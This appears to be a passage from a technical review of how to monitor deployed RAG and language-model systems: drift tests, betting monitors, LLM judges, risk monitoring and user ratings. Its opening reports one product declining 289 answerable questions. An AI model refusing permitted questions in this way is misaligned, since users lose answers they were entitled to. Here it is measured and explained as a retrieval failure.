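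All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, one of the companies tested, though they released their records and their product didn't lead on their main score. The prompts for OpenAI RAG and Gemini RAG included an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but the prompt for CustomGPT.ai's product did not. Gemini's result therefore occurred despite that instruction. Every product ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and higher settings might give different results.

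Repeating 18 questions three times doesn't provide 54 independent tests. When each question is counted once, CustomGPT.ai answered 3 canaries and OpenAI answered 4, which is no evidence of a difference. The contrast with Gemini is too large to be explained by the repetition.

In the published counts, canaries made up only 1.8% of the questions. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 45 canary trials and 289 trials whose answers were in the knowledge base, so only about 13% of its refusals concerned missing content, compared with about 42% for OpenAI RAG. In 258 of the 289 unnecessary refusals, CustomGPT.ai's product returned no citations, which suggests that the retriever had found nothing useful. Declining was reasonable given what the language model received, but an operator who reads declined questions to find missing documents will have to set these unnecessary refusals aside.

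When a wrong answer lost 4 points and any answer to a canary counted as wrong, OpenAI RAG scored 0.862, Gemini RAG 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai 0.767. The gap between the last two could be due to chance. When the penalty was 9 points, CustomGPT.ai scored higher than Gemini RAG, so a cautious system is the better choice only if wrong answers do the operator enough harm.

### Whether detectors survive a shift

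A detector is also trained on questions, so a distribution shift can make it unreliable just when the operator needs it. Two detectors from 2026 gave very different results when researchers tested them on unfamiliar collections.

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) predict whether a language model will answer correctly from memory. Their detector is a small network that reads the numbers a middle layer of the model computes while processing the question. GPT-4o graded the model's answers to provide the training labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers trained the detector on one of four collections and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when the detector could also read the answer.

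*RAGScope* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) predicts whether a finished answer is faithful to its source text. Its simplest measure is the share of the answer's words that don't occur in that text. A trained version combines this with other measures, such as the length of the answer and whether its numbers appear in the text. On 14,900 examples from six sources, the trained version had an AUROC of 0.879 when trained on examples from all six. When the researchers held out each source in turn, its average AUROC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than chance. On one held-out source it was 0.218, meaning that the trained version mostly ranked faithful answers as riskier than unfaithful ones. The simple word measure, which needs no training, averaged 0.644.

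The most likely reason is that the link between these surface measures and faithfulness varies by source. A number missing from the text is suspicious in a reading test, where a good answer may copy a phrase, but not necessarily in a finance test, where a good answer may be a sum that the text never states. Weights learned on the reading test can therefore count against good answers on the finance test. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator had a milder form of this weakness, since one of its most useful inputs was passage length, which differs between collections.

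DRIFT's signal comes from inside the model that will give the answer, and a state associated with not knowing a fact may look similar for trivia and for web searches. However, DRIFT's test was also easier. The same model answered every question, GPT-4o graded all the answers the same way, and three of the four collections contained short factual questions, whereas RAGScope's sources ranged from finance to biomedicine and differed in the form of their answers. The two results therefore don't show that internal signals would have kept working under the shift that made RAGScope fail.

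DRIFT also doesn't measure what most RAG operators need to know, which is whether the knowledge base contains the answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested models without documents, so their detector estimates whether a model can answer from what it learned in training. It would correctly flag a question about the shop's price for a battery, whether or not the price is in the knowledge base. The researchers say it can't detect errors that the model learned from incorrect training data. It also needs the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell a model as an online service usually don't provide.

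RINSE offers some evidence that a detector for retrieved passages can transfer to new collections. For each collection, Chen and colleagues fitted RINSE's coverage measure, internal-state measure and scaling without examples from that collection, and they kept the three weights equal throughout. Its scores averaged 0.837 but ranged from 0.684 to 0.973.

Where transfer fails, a few labels from the new traffic can help. With 25 labelled examples from the new source, the trained version of RAGScope reached 0.639, about the same as the simple word measure. It reached 0.665 with 50 and 0.685 with 200. Liu and colleagues therefore advise using the simple measure until such labels are available. If 2% of a shop's questions are unanswerable, a random sample of 200 would contain only about four of them, too few to measure a detection rate. Canaries can supply the rest, provided they resemble the unanswerable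 questions that customers ask.

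## Detecting a change in the questions that arrive

A threshold for declining questions stays reliable only while new questions resemble the ones the operator used to set it. To detect a change, the operator has to compare many recent questions with many older ones, preferably from a period when the system worked well, because every system receives some odd questions even when the mix hasn't changed.

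### Comparing two batches by their scores

Li and colleagues extended their test for single questions to whole batches. Each question again receives a relevance score, such as its similarity to the nearest chunk. For any score t, let F_old(t) be the share of old questions that score t or less, and F_new(t) the same share for the new ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two shares:

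D = largest value of |F_old(t) − F_new(t)| over all t

Suppose 20% of the shop's old questions and 34% of its new ones have a similarity of 0.5 or less, and no other score separates the batches by more. D is then 0.14. With n old questions and m new ones, the test reports a change if

D > √(−ln(a/2) × (n + m) / (2nm))

where a is the false alarm rate the operator accepts. The table gives this limit for equal batches with a = 0.05. The last column is the number of new questions that would trigger an alarm if each of them fitted the documents worse than every old question did.

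| Questions per batch | D must exceed | Badly fitting questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.272 | 14 |
| 300 | 0.111 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 193 |

The shop's gap of 0.14 would count as a change with 300 questions per batch but not with 50. If the old batch stays small, enlarging the new one makes smaller gaps detectable only up to a point. With 300 old questions and 10,000 new ones, a gap must still exceed 0.080 to count as a change.

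Li and colleagues tried the test on their medical textbooks with 50 questions per batch, repeating each comparison 500 times. When 30% of the new batch consisted of common-sense questions, the test raised an alarm every time, because nearly all of these questions fitted the textbooks worse than the known questions did, and 30% of 50 is 15, one more than the test needs. Medical exam questions from MMLU had scores that overlapped with those of the known questions, so they had to make up at least 60% of the batch before the test raised an alarm every time.

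The paper's introduction mistakenly links a large p-value to a shift. The experiments use the correct rule, which is to report a shift when p is below 0.05. A small p-value means that two batches from the same mix of questions would rarely differ this much by chance.

At high volume, the test becomes too sensitive to be useful on its own. With 10,000 questions per batch, it raises an alarm if the share of low-scoring questions rises from 10% to 12%. That change is probably real, but it may be too small to matter. An operator can decide in advance how large a change deserves attention and ignore smaller ones. The test does not measure whether a change of that size has made the answers worse.

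Reducing each question to one score also hides some changes. If customers ask less about orders and more about returns, and the documents cover both well, the scores may hardly change. Li and colleagues say an alarm may mean the knowledge base needs updating, but a change in how customers phrase their questions can also cause an alarm, and adding documents would then be the wrong fix.

### Training a classifier to tell the batches apart

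An operator can use a classifier to detect differences between old and new questions. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure. The operator labels every old question 0 and every new one 1, shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a test set. The classifier is trained on the first set to predict the labels, then tested on the second. If both batches come from the same mix, the questions give no clue to their labels, and the classifier should get about half of them right.

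If the mix of questions hasn't changed, accuracy on N test questions varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022). For a false alarm rate of 5%, accuracy must therefore exceed about 54.7% with 300 test questions, or 50.8% with 10,000, to signal a change. The paper adds that the method is unsuitable for small collections, because the questions used for training can't contribute to the test result, and that it misses some real changes, because accuracy ignores how confident the predictions were.

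Accuracy also gives a rough idea of the size of the change. A classifier that is right 51% of the time can barely distinguish the batches, however small the p-value, while one that is right 90% of the time has found an obvious difference. MAUVE, which Seegmiller and Preum used to compare user groups, also measures size, but with a classifier the operator can read the new questions it identified most confidently and see what they have in common. Sometimes the change will be harmless, such as many customers mentioning Christmas in December.

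### Checking after every question

An operator using batch tests must wait until a batch is full before checking for a change. Repeating the tests also produces false alarms. If an operator runs a weekly test at a significance level of 0.05 and nothing changes, the chance of at least one alarm in a year is 93%, assuming the weeks are independent.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should monitor a running score and stop as soon as it crosses a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare under normal conditions. Xie also warns that interactions with a language model depend on one another. For example, users respond to earlier answers, so ten follow-up questions from one customer carry less information than ten questions from ten different customers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit above assumes independent questions, so a few talkative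 customers could push the test statistic past it without any wider change.

In October 2026, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, proposed a monitor that also learns what to look for. It works like a gambler who puts in one new unit of money at every question and bets that the questions have changed. The gambler's total after question t is

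M(t) = (1 + M(t − 1)) × (1 + bet × return), starting from M(0) = 0

To calculate the return, the monitor trains a classifier on the questions that have already arrived. The classifier gives high scores to questions that seem to come from after a change. The return is the next question's score minus the average score of a calibration set, a fixed sample from before monitoring began. The bet limits how much of the total is at risk, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.5 throughout.

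The monitor raises an alarm when M(t) reaches 1/a. If nothing has changed, the average return is zero and the gambler can't expect to make a profit. The expected total is then just the number of units put in, so it takes at least 1/a questions on average to reach the limit. If the questions have changed, the gains compound. These are the results for a = 0.0001 if the gain, meaning bet × return, is the same at every question:

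| Gain per question | Alarm at question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 463 |
| 0.05 | 127 |
| 0.1 | 72 |

The gain would be 0.1 if the calibration questions scored 0.4 on average and every new question scored 0.6, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Real returns fluctuate, so a false alarm can come well before question 10,000. An operator also has to consider traffic when choosing *a*, because at 1,000 questions a day, an average of 10,000 questions between false alarms is only ten days.

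The guarantee is approximate because the calibration set only estimates how questions scored before the change. It becomes exact as the set grows. In simulations, 30 calibration examples were enough to keep false alarms about as rare as intended, but 10 were too few when the target was 10,000. The proof also requires independent questions, the assumption Xie doubts. Taking one question from each conversation would reduce the dependence but slow detection. The classifier must also never learn from the calibration set, because its scores there would no longer reflect how it scores unseen questions from before the change.

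### Reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues tested several versions of the monitor. One trained its classifier on embeddings. Another had GPT-4.1-mini extract key phrases from each text, grouped them into topics and looked for topics that had become more or less common. The model then turned those topics into yes/no questions, such as "Does the review mention ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?", and answered them for each text. A combined version averaged the totals from these two monitors. The researchers created the first three changes below by altering the mix of examples, and the fourth came from a real deployment.

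| Stream | Change | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Yes/no questions, then combined |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% | Combined, then yes/no questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rose from 30% to 95% | Combined, then yes/no questions |
| Edits to clinical notes | The vendor updated the AI scribe | Combined and embeddings |

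For comparison, the researchers ran monitors that checked for a fixed kind of change. One was given a description of the change it was meant to detect, but it was still slow on the restaurant reviews, apparently because the description's embedding didn't match how real reviews mention ambiance. The fixed monitors also used a different alarm statistic and had to divide the 30 calibration examples between two purposes, so learning what to check for may not explain the whole difference in speed.

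The clinical data came from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts notes and doctors correct them. The vendor updated the scribe on 25 February 2026 and disclosed little beyond the date. Zhou and colleagues had 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. The monitors received the doctor's edits to each draft. Every monitor that learned what to watch for detected the update much sooner than the fixed ones.

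Embeddings worked better here because the update had changed the overall structure of the drafts, which affected many features at once. The yes/no questions were slower but easier to act on, and staff who run the scribe found them more useful because they showed what had changed. Over 18 test streams, the questions about unneeded content in the drafts applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% afterwards. Rheumatologists also reported that the new drafts contained less unnecessary information.

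The scribe experiment shows that the method can find a real change in text from a deployed system, but it used edits to drafts rather than questions from users. All the changes tested were also sudden and lasting, while a shop's customers may change over several months. A slow change is harder to detect because the first affected questions produce only small gains. The clinical repetitions also overlapped, since each stream drew its 150 post-update notes from the same 190, so agreement between streams is weaker evidence than agreement between hospitals would be.

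Cost could limit the use of the yes/no version in a busy system. Monitoring a clinical stream of at most 250 notes cost a median of $13.59, more than 5 cents per note, and monitoring a restaurant stream of up to 350 reviews cost $2.26. The language model that answers the yes/no questions must also stay the same. If its provider replaces it without notice, the answers can change even though the users haven't, and the monitor may raise a false alarm.

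The embedding version probably misses some changes too. It looks for the point where the average embedding changed most, then draws a simple boundary between earlier and later texts. Yang warns in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* that detectors based on averages and similar statistics may miss changes that rearrange embeddings without moving these statistics much. For example, questions about very small and very large shoes could replace some questions about medium sizes without changing the average.

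Xie suggests responding to an alarm by recalibrating the system, switching to a fallback, asking people to review answers, or suspending the affected feature. The change may invalidate earlier guarantees, such as the false alarm rate of the test for unanswerable questions.

### Monitoring without reading the questions

All these methods need access to the questions or their embeddings, which privacy rules may forbid. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, August 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a system Microsoft uses in office software with hundreds of millions of users. Most of the paper concerns requests to create or edit documents, but one case involves questions about Excel files.

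ProxyDrift replaces the text of each interaction with labels in 21 categories. A language model inside the protected environment assigns the labels in 17 categories, including the user's intent, subject, formality and urgency. Ordinary software determines the other four: length in characters, length in words, language and the types of any attached files. For "Summarise this spreadsheet for my boss by noon!!", the labels might include summarization, informal, high urgency, English, Excel file and 1–10 words. Only the labels leave the protected environment. Each day, the system counts how often each label and each pair of labels occurs.

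To compare a test set with live traffic, ProxyDrift calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance for each category. Let P be the shares of the labels in live traffic, O their shares in the test set, and R the average of P and O. Then

distance = √{[½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(O‖R)] / ln 2}

MAUVE also uses KL divergence. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no labels in common. For the shop's three question types, the distance between the tuning mix and the deployment mix is 0.348.

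A value of 0.348 is hard to judge alone, so Levit and colleagues compare it with chance. They repeatedly shuffle the test set's shares among the labels and calculate the average distance to live traffic:

alignment = 1 − distance / average distance after shuffling

Levit and colleagues replace negative results with 0. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the test set is no closer than a random shuffle. The shop's shares have six possible orders, and their average distance is 0.374, so the alignment is 1 − 0.348/0.374, or about 0.07. The score is this low partly because the deployment questions are divided fairly evenly among the three types, so shuffling the tuning shares hardly makes the match worse. The same distance can give a better score in a category where live traffic is concentrated on one label, although Levit and colleagues call the score universally comparable.

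The overall alignment is a weighted average across categories. Experts give more weight to the categories they consider important, such as intent. The formula then reduces the weight of any category that mostly repeats information from others. For example, if length in words supplied 90% of the information in length in characters, length in characters would keep 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of its weight.

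A fixed set of labels can only reveal changes that affect those labels. When the shop starts selling electric bicycles, ProxyDrift might show more troubleshooting questions about sports or technology, but it has no label for bicycles. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between sensitivity to expected changes and breadth. Their monitor can generate new yes/no questions as the texts change, but doing so requires reading the texts.

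Removing the text reduces the privacy risk but doesn't eliminate it. An unusual combination of language, subject, file type and urgency may still narrow down who wrote a message, particularly in a small company. ProxyDrift stores each interaction's labels before adding them up, and Levit and colleagues don't report testing whether anyone could identify users from these records.

### Building a test set that matches the traffic

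Levit and colleagues first used the alignment score to check Microsoft's existing test set for creating Excel documents, which product teams had assembled by hand over the years to cover the software's functions. Its overall alignment with traffic from 2 to 8 April 2026 was 0.284. The researchers then generated two replacements of about 1,000 sets of labels each. Drawing every label independently gave an alignment of 0.897, while preserving some of the links between labels gave 0.917.

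Independent draws produce implausible requests, such as a legal document in a casual tone. To avoid them, the second sampler connects the categories in a tree, choosing the links that capture the most shared information. It draws a label for the root category, then draws each other label according to how often it occurs with the label already drawn for the neighbouring category. If subject were linked to document type, for example, drawing "law" would make a spreadsheet less likely than drawing "business" would. When the data contain too few examples of a combination, the sampler relies more on each label's overall share. A language model then turns each complete set of labels into a request.

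The high alignment scores are weak evidence that these requests are realistic. Both samplers used label shares from the same week of traffic that the researchers used to score the results, so a close match was almost inevitable. Scoring against a later week would have been a better test. The alignment score also checks one category at a time, so it doesn't directly measure whether the combinations of categories are realistic. Levit and colleagues attribute the second sampler's lead of 0.02 to more realistic combinations, but it could be due to chance.

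An LLM judge gave the Excel assistant lower scores on the matched requests than on the old test set. On a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy fell from 4.29 to 3.71 and reliability from 3.85 to 3.44, and the average fall was about 0.3. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old test set had made the assistant look better than it was. This is plausible because developers who write tests for functions they know may avoid the requests that cause trouble. But generated requests could also be harder than real ones with the same labels. The comparison doesn't include judge scores for a sample of live requests, which would show which test set better reflected the assistant's performance in real use.

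Two further experiments examined the generated text. In the first, a language model wrote three requests from each of 450 sets of labels, and the classifier then labelled those requests. The average difference between the original labels and the classifier's was 0.282 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.158 after the researchers merged confusing labels and rewrote definitions. They measured this improvement on the same 450 sets that had guided the revision, so they probably overestimated it. Consistent labels also aren't necessarily correct, because both models may apply a label wrongly in the same way. The alignment scores of 0.284 and 0.917 predate this revision.

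In the second experiment, a language model had to tell 100 generated requests from 100 user requests. It was right 54% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. When given a list of typical signs of generated text, such as polished grammar, it was right 65% of the time, well above chance, and recognised 39% of the generated requests, up from 16%. A classifier trained on examples, as in the two-sample tests above, might find more differences than a model working from instructions.

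The remaining differences between generated and real questions affect retrieval. The signs of human writing included typos, missing context and switches between languages within a request. In *Out of Style*, typos reduced both retrievers' recall by more than a tenth, so a RAG system could do better on polished generated questions than on real ones with identical labels. An operator who builds a matched test set this way would have to add realistic errors separately.

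### Questions about Excel files

Levit and colleagues also used labels to look for weaknesses in Microsoft Copilot's answers to questions about Excel workbooks. They had 2,346 questions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. New labels recorded whether answering a question required formulas, filters or sorting, charts, or cell styling. In half of the data, they compared each label's share of negative ratings with the overall share. They used the negative cases from the other half to check a repair.

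| What the question required | z-value | Negative cases that became satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Filters or sorting | +1.77 | 2 of 5 |
| Formulas | +1.49 | 3 of 5 |
| Charts | +1.15 | 1 of 5 |
| Cell styling | +0.57 | 2 of 5 |

A z-value is the difference from the overall share divided by the variation expected by chance. By convention, a difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, though a stricter limit would be appropriate for four comparisons. None of the labels reached even the usual limit. All four differences point in the same direction, which is a good reason to look more closely, but it is unclear whether these questions really received more negative ratings.

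The closer look found that the software that converted workbooks into text for the language model had left out some of their contents to save space. The engineers changed it to preserve formulas, filter and sort settings, data validation rules and merged cells. The omission explains the failures better than the ratings do, since the model can't explain a formula that is missing from its input.

The evidence that the repair worked is weak. Levit and colleagues checked only five negative cases for each label, and 8 of the 20 became satisfactory. For formula questions, 3 of the 5 did, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They don't report rerunning the old version on the same cases, although a language model may give a better answer on a second attempt without any repair. They also chose only cases that had gone wrong, so they couldn't detect whether the change made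 good answers worse. On questions from public spreadsheet tests, accuracy rose by 16.7 to 55.6 percentage points, depending on the label.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for user satisfaction. Its description of the data reports 26.8% positive ratings for the Excel questions and 70.5% for a separate set of 5,300 document requests. Its analysis uses a negative share of 29.5% for the Excel questions, which implies 70.5% positive, and a positive share of 27% for the document requests. The two figures appear to be swapped in one part of the paper, so the share of rated Excel answers that left users dissatisfied could be either about three in ten or about seven in ten.

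## Measuring whether answers have become worse

A monitor that compares questions would probably raise an alarm even when the change in questions does little harm, as with the move from orders to returns in the shop's table.

Answers can also get worse while the questions stay the same, for example if the shop changes its return policy but the old one stays in the knowledge base. The settings used to run a model can also affect its reliability. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, varying the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) and the quantization (how coarsely it rounds its internal numbers to save memory). Although the tasks stayed the same, evaluations that assumed unchanged settings substantially overstated the models' reliability in deployment.

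Monitoring questions requires no grading and can give a warning before many users have received bad answers. Grading answers measures what the operator cares about, but it takes people's time and happens after users have read the answers. The two methods work well together because continuously grading a small random sample can catch declines that leave the questions unchanged, and the operator can grade more answers when monitoring detects a change in the questions.

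### How many answers to grade

Suppose accuracy was p₀ and the operator wants to detect a fall to p₁. A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and requires an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. The number of graded answers is then about

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. The last column below applies to a group that sends 5% of the questions, if the operator samples all traffic at random.

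| Fall in accuracy | Graded answers | Random sample for a 5% group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 1,380 |
| 90% to 85% | 252 | 5,040 |
| 90% to 88% | 1,471 | 29,420 |

The formula treats the old accuracy as known. If the operator has to estimate it, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 540 graded answers from each period. At three minutes per answer, grading 250 answers takes one person about 12 hours, and grading 5,000 takes 250 hours.

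If business customers send 5% of the shop's questions, a random sample of 250 contains only about 12 of theirs. A drop in their accuracy from 90% to 50% lowers the overall figure by just 2 points, which takes nearly 1,500 random answers to detect. If the operator instead sampled only eight answers, all to business customers, and raised an alarm at three or more errors, it would detect that drop 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 4%.

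To calculate overall accuracy from such a sample, the operator has to weight each group by its real share of the traffic. Deliberate sampling works only for groups the operator can identify, so the operator still needs some random sampling to find problems elsewhere.

### Language models as graders

An LLM judge can grade many more answers than people can, and it can be accurate when it has the correct answer for comparison. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), such a judge agreed with a human on 98% to 100% of responses to factual questions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with official answers to legal questions agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's responses. The judge rejected answers that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted answers that people rejected in 0.9%, so GPT-4o's measured accuracy was 72.0% with human grading and 62.1% with the judge.

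An operator could still notice a decline if the error stayed constant at 10 points, but a shift in the questions can change the error. The legal judge accepted 85% of the correct answers. If it accepted only 75% of correct answers to a new kind of question, measured accuracy would fall from 62% to 55% even though the answers were as good as before. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes correcting for the judge's rates of true and false acceptance, using separate rates where the judge's performance varies. Operators need human grades to measure those rates on new questions.

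Live questions usually have no reference answer, so a model judging the responses has to rely on its own knowledge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model's ability at a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of a judge that lacks the latest COVID-19 guidelines and therefore favors an outdated answer. In *PIE* (2025), a judge without reference answers predicted performance poorly.

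Training a judge on graded examples doesn't remove the problem. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that nearly every judge was worse at grading new responses when the questions were also absent from its training. Long specialist answers are also difficult to grade. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested models on a Polish legal qualification exam, automatic grades differed substantially from human ones.

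For a private knowledge base, the operator can give the judge the retrieved documents, but then the judge mainly checks whether the answer agrees with them. If the retriever selects the shop's old policy, the judge will probably accept "30 days" as correct.

### Correcting machine grades with a few human ones

In prediction-powered risk monitoring, an operator uses a small number of human grades to correct a large number of machine grades. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate in this way:

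error rate = machine estimate on the large sample + (human estimate − machine estimate on the small sample)

Suppose a machine judge marks 8% of 1,500 answers as wrong. On a separate sample of 100 answers, people mark 15% as wrong and the judge marks 9%. The corrected error rate is 8 + (15 − 9) = 14%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is inaccurate, provided that both samples are drawn at random from the same traffic. An inaccurate judge does make the estimate noisier, so the method can multiply both of the judge's error rates by a weight. The weight is low when machine and human grades have been weakly correlated in recent data, and at zero the estimate uses only the human grades.

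The monitor calculates a lower bound on the average error rate over all steps since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the error rate before release plus a tolerance the operator chooses. As with the betting monitors, the bounds account for checking after every step. The default settings allow a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024, using questions from collections such as MMLU and PubMedQA. Each step supplied 1 human label and 15 machine labels. A machine label was another model's answer, and Qwen2-VL-2B counted as wrong if it answered differently. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions, and the true average error passed the limit at step 280. The method raised the alarm at about step 500, while a monitor that used only human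 labels raised it at about step 530.

The machine labels therefore saved about 30 human labels out of 530, at a cost of some 7,500 machine labels. Better labellers saved more, and so did adjusting the weight from recent data:

| Model supplying machine labels | Alarm step, fixed weight | Alarm step, adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
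| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The design of the test may have limited the gain from the weaker labellers. The researchers chose the harder questions because Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered them wrongly, so related models probably mislabelled many of them too. Machine labels also widen the range of values that each step's estimate can take, which loosens the lower bound unless the labels reduce the noise enough to compensate.

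Much of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period. If the error rate jumped at step 200 and then stayed level, the average had moved only 29% of the way to the new rate by step 280. After 2,000 good steps instead of 200, the same jump would have taken until step 2,800 to push the average past the limit. An operator could restart the monitor periodically, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. The test also used answer keys as its human labels, while a real operator has to wait for people to grade answers, and the graders may disagree.

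### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The cost of a judge rises with traffic, so operators usually judge only a small share of answers. Several methods use the model's confidence instead of grading new answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced one for image and text classifiers, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

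The operator starts with graded tuning questions and finds the confidence threshold at which the share of answers above it equals the accuracy. If the shop's assistant got 900 of 1,000 test questions right, the threshold is the value that 900 answers exceed. If only 82% of live answers exceed it later, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The true accuracy is

share above the threshold − wrong answers above it + right answers below it

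where all three terms are shares of the total. The last two cancel out on the tuning questions because of how the operator chose the threshold. The estimate is correct after a shift only if they still cancel out, and checking that requires grades.

Garg and colleagues proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. A concept shift can change the correct answer without affecting the questions or the assistant's confidence. The operator therefore has to assume something about how correct answers relate to questions in the new traffic. If that relation hasn't changed and every kind of new question was already in the test set, reweighting the old results gives the new accuracy, as in the shop's table.

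On Amazon reviews, a DistilBERT classifier's estimated accuracy was off by an average of 1.6 points. The method did worse on images that belonged to a familiar class but showed a kind of object absent from training. Across four such image collections, the average error was 4 to 10 points for kinds of object seen in training and 7 to 18 points for new kinds. The larger errors therefore occurred on the inputs that most resemble a coverage gap, where an operator most needs an accurate estimate.

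A guarantee calculated before release has a similar limit. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on a RAG system's average error from graded examples. If 10% of 250 graded answers are wrong, the bound is about 15% at 95% confidence. The basic bound applies only to questions from the same mix as the graded examples. An extension covers limited shifts in that mix, but the operator has to know how large the shift could be.

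*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) tested the threshold method on nine language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. It measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when a model gives similar probabilities to many possible next words. On ten collections of maths and science questions, the best version of the method had a median error of 8 percentage points, which is too large to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%.

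Their own estimator combines several entropy statistics and was better at ranking collections than at estimating their accuracy. With graded answers from one easy and one hard collection, its estimates for the other eight collections correlated at 0.90 or higher with true accuracy for eight of the nine models. The collections ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad problems, which made them easier to rank than a shop's question types would be. The choice of graded examples mattered more than the choice of estimator. Median errors were 20 to 27 points with examples from one collection and 6 to 16 points with examples from four.

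Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tried the estimator on open-ended requests in 11 categories, using GPT-5.4-mini's scores as the measure of quality. For four models, its estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with those scores. For the other five, the evidence didn't rule out a correlation of zero. Good results on maths and science didn't guarantee good results on open-ended requests, so an operator would have to test the method on their own model and traffic.

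Confidence can also stay high because of words that have nothing to do with the facts. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) studied models that list the names in a text in a fixed format. On tweets, the average probability of the whole output stayed above 0.9 even when the output was wrong, apparently because most of it was formatting that the models could predict almost perfectly. Similarly, a support answer made up mostly of polite stock phrases could have a high average probability even if the price in it had a low one. More generally, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most confidence methods give similar scores even when the meaning of an answer changes.

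Researchers disagree about whether training a confidence score helps. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), trained estimators had learned which regions of the embedding space contained easy questions, and this didn't transfer to a different mix of questions. On that mix, the average log-probability of the model's own words, which needs no training, worked better. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports the opposite result. On biomedical questions from a collection absent from training, a trained score had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for log-probability and 0.65 for an LLM judge. The results may conflict because the trained scores used different information.

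Larger models' confidence may be a more useful signal. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found a strong correlation between GPT-4o's average confidence on a task and its performance on that task. But the tasks involved predicting a label from other data and did not test whether a knowledge base contained the answer.

### Ratings from users

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let the operator collect grades without paying graders, but few people click them. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of a chat assistant for software developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns over nine weeks. At that rate, collecting 250 ratings would take about 45,000 turns. Users who leave no rating aren't necessarily satisfied. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users, and of those who explained why they had left no feedback, 34.6% didn't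 know about the option and 26.9% lacked the time or interest.

The people who click are also unusual. If a share q of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users click with probabilities r₁ and r₂, then the share of ratings that are positive is

q × r₁ / [q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂]

These invented figures for the shop show how misleading that share can be:

| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Positive ratings |
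|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 47% |
| 85% | 1% | 10% | 36% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% | 64% |
| 85% | 2% | 10% | 53% |

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns against comparing their absolute levels with general traffic but treats trends over time as informative. The first two rows support the use of trends, because the rating falls when satisfaction falls. But the trend is reliable only if people's clicking habits stay the same. Between the first row and the last, those habits change, and positive ratings rise by 6 points although satisfaction falls by 5. A new group of users could change clicking habits in the same way.

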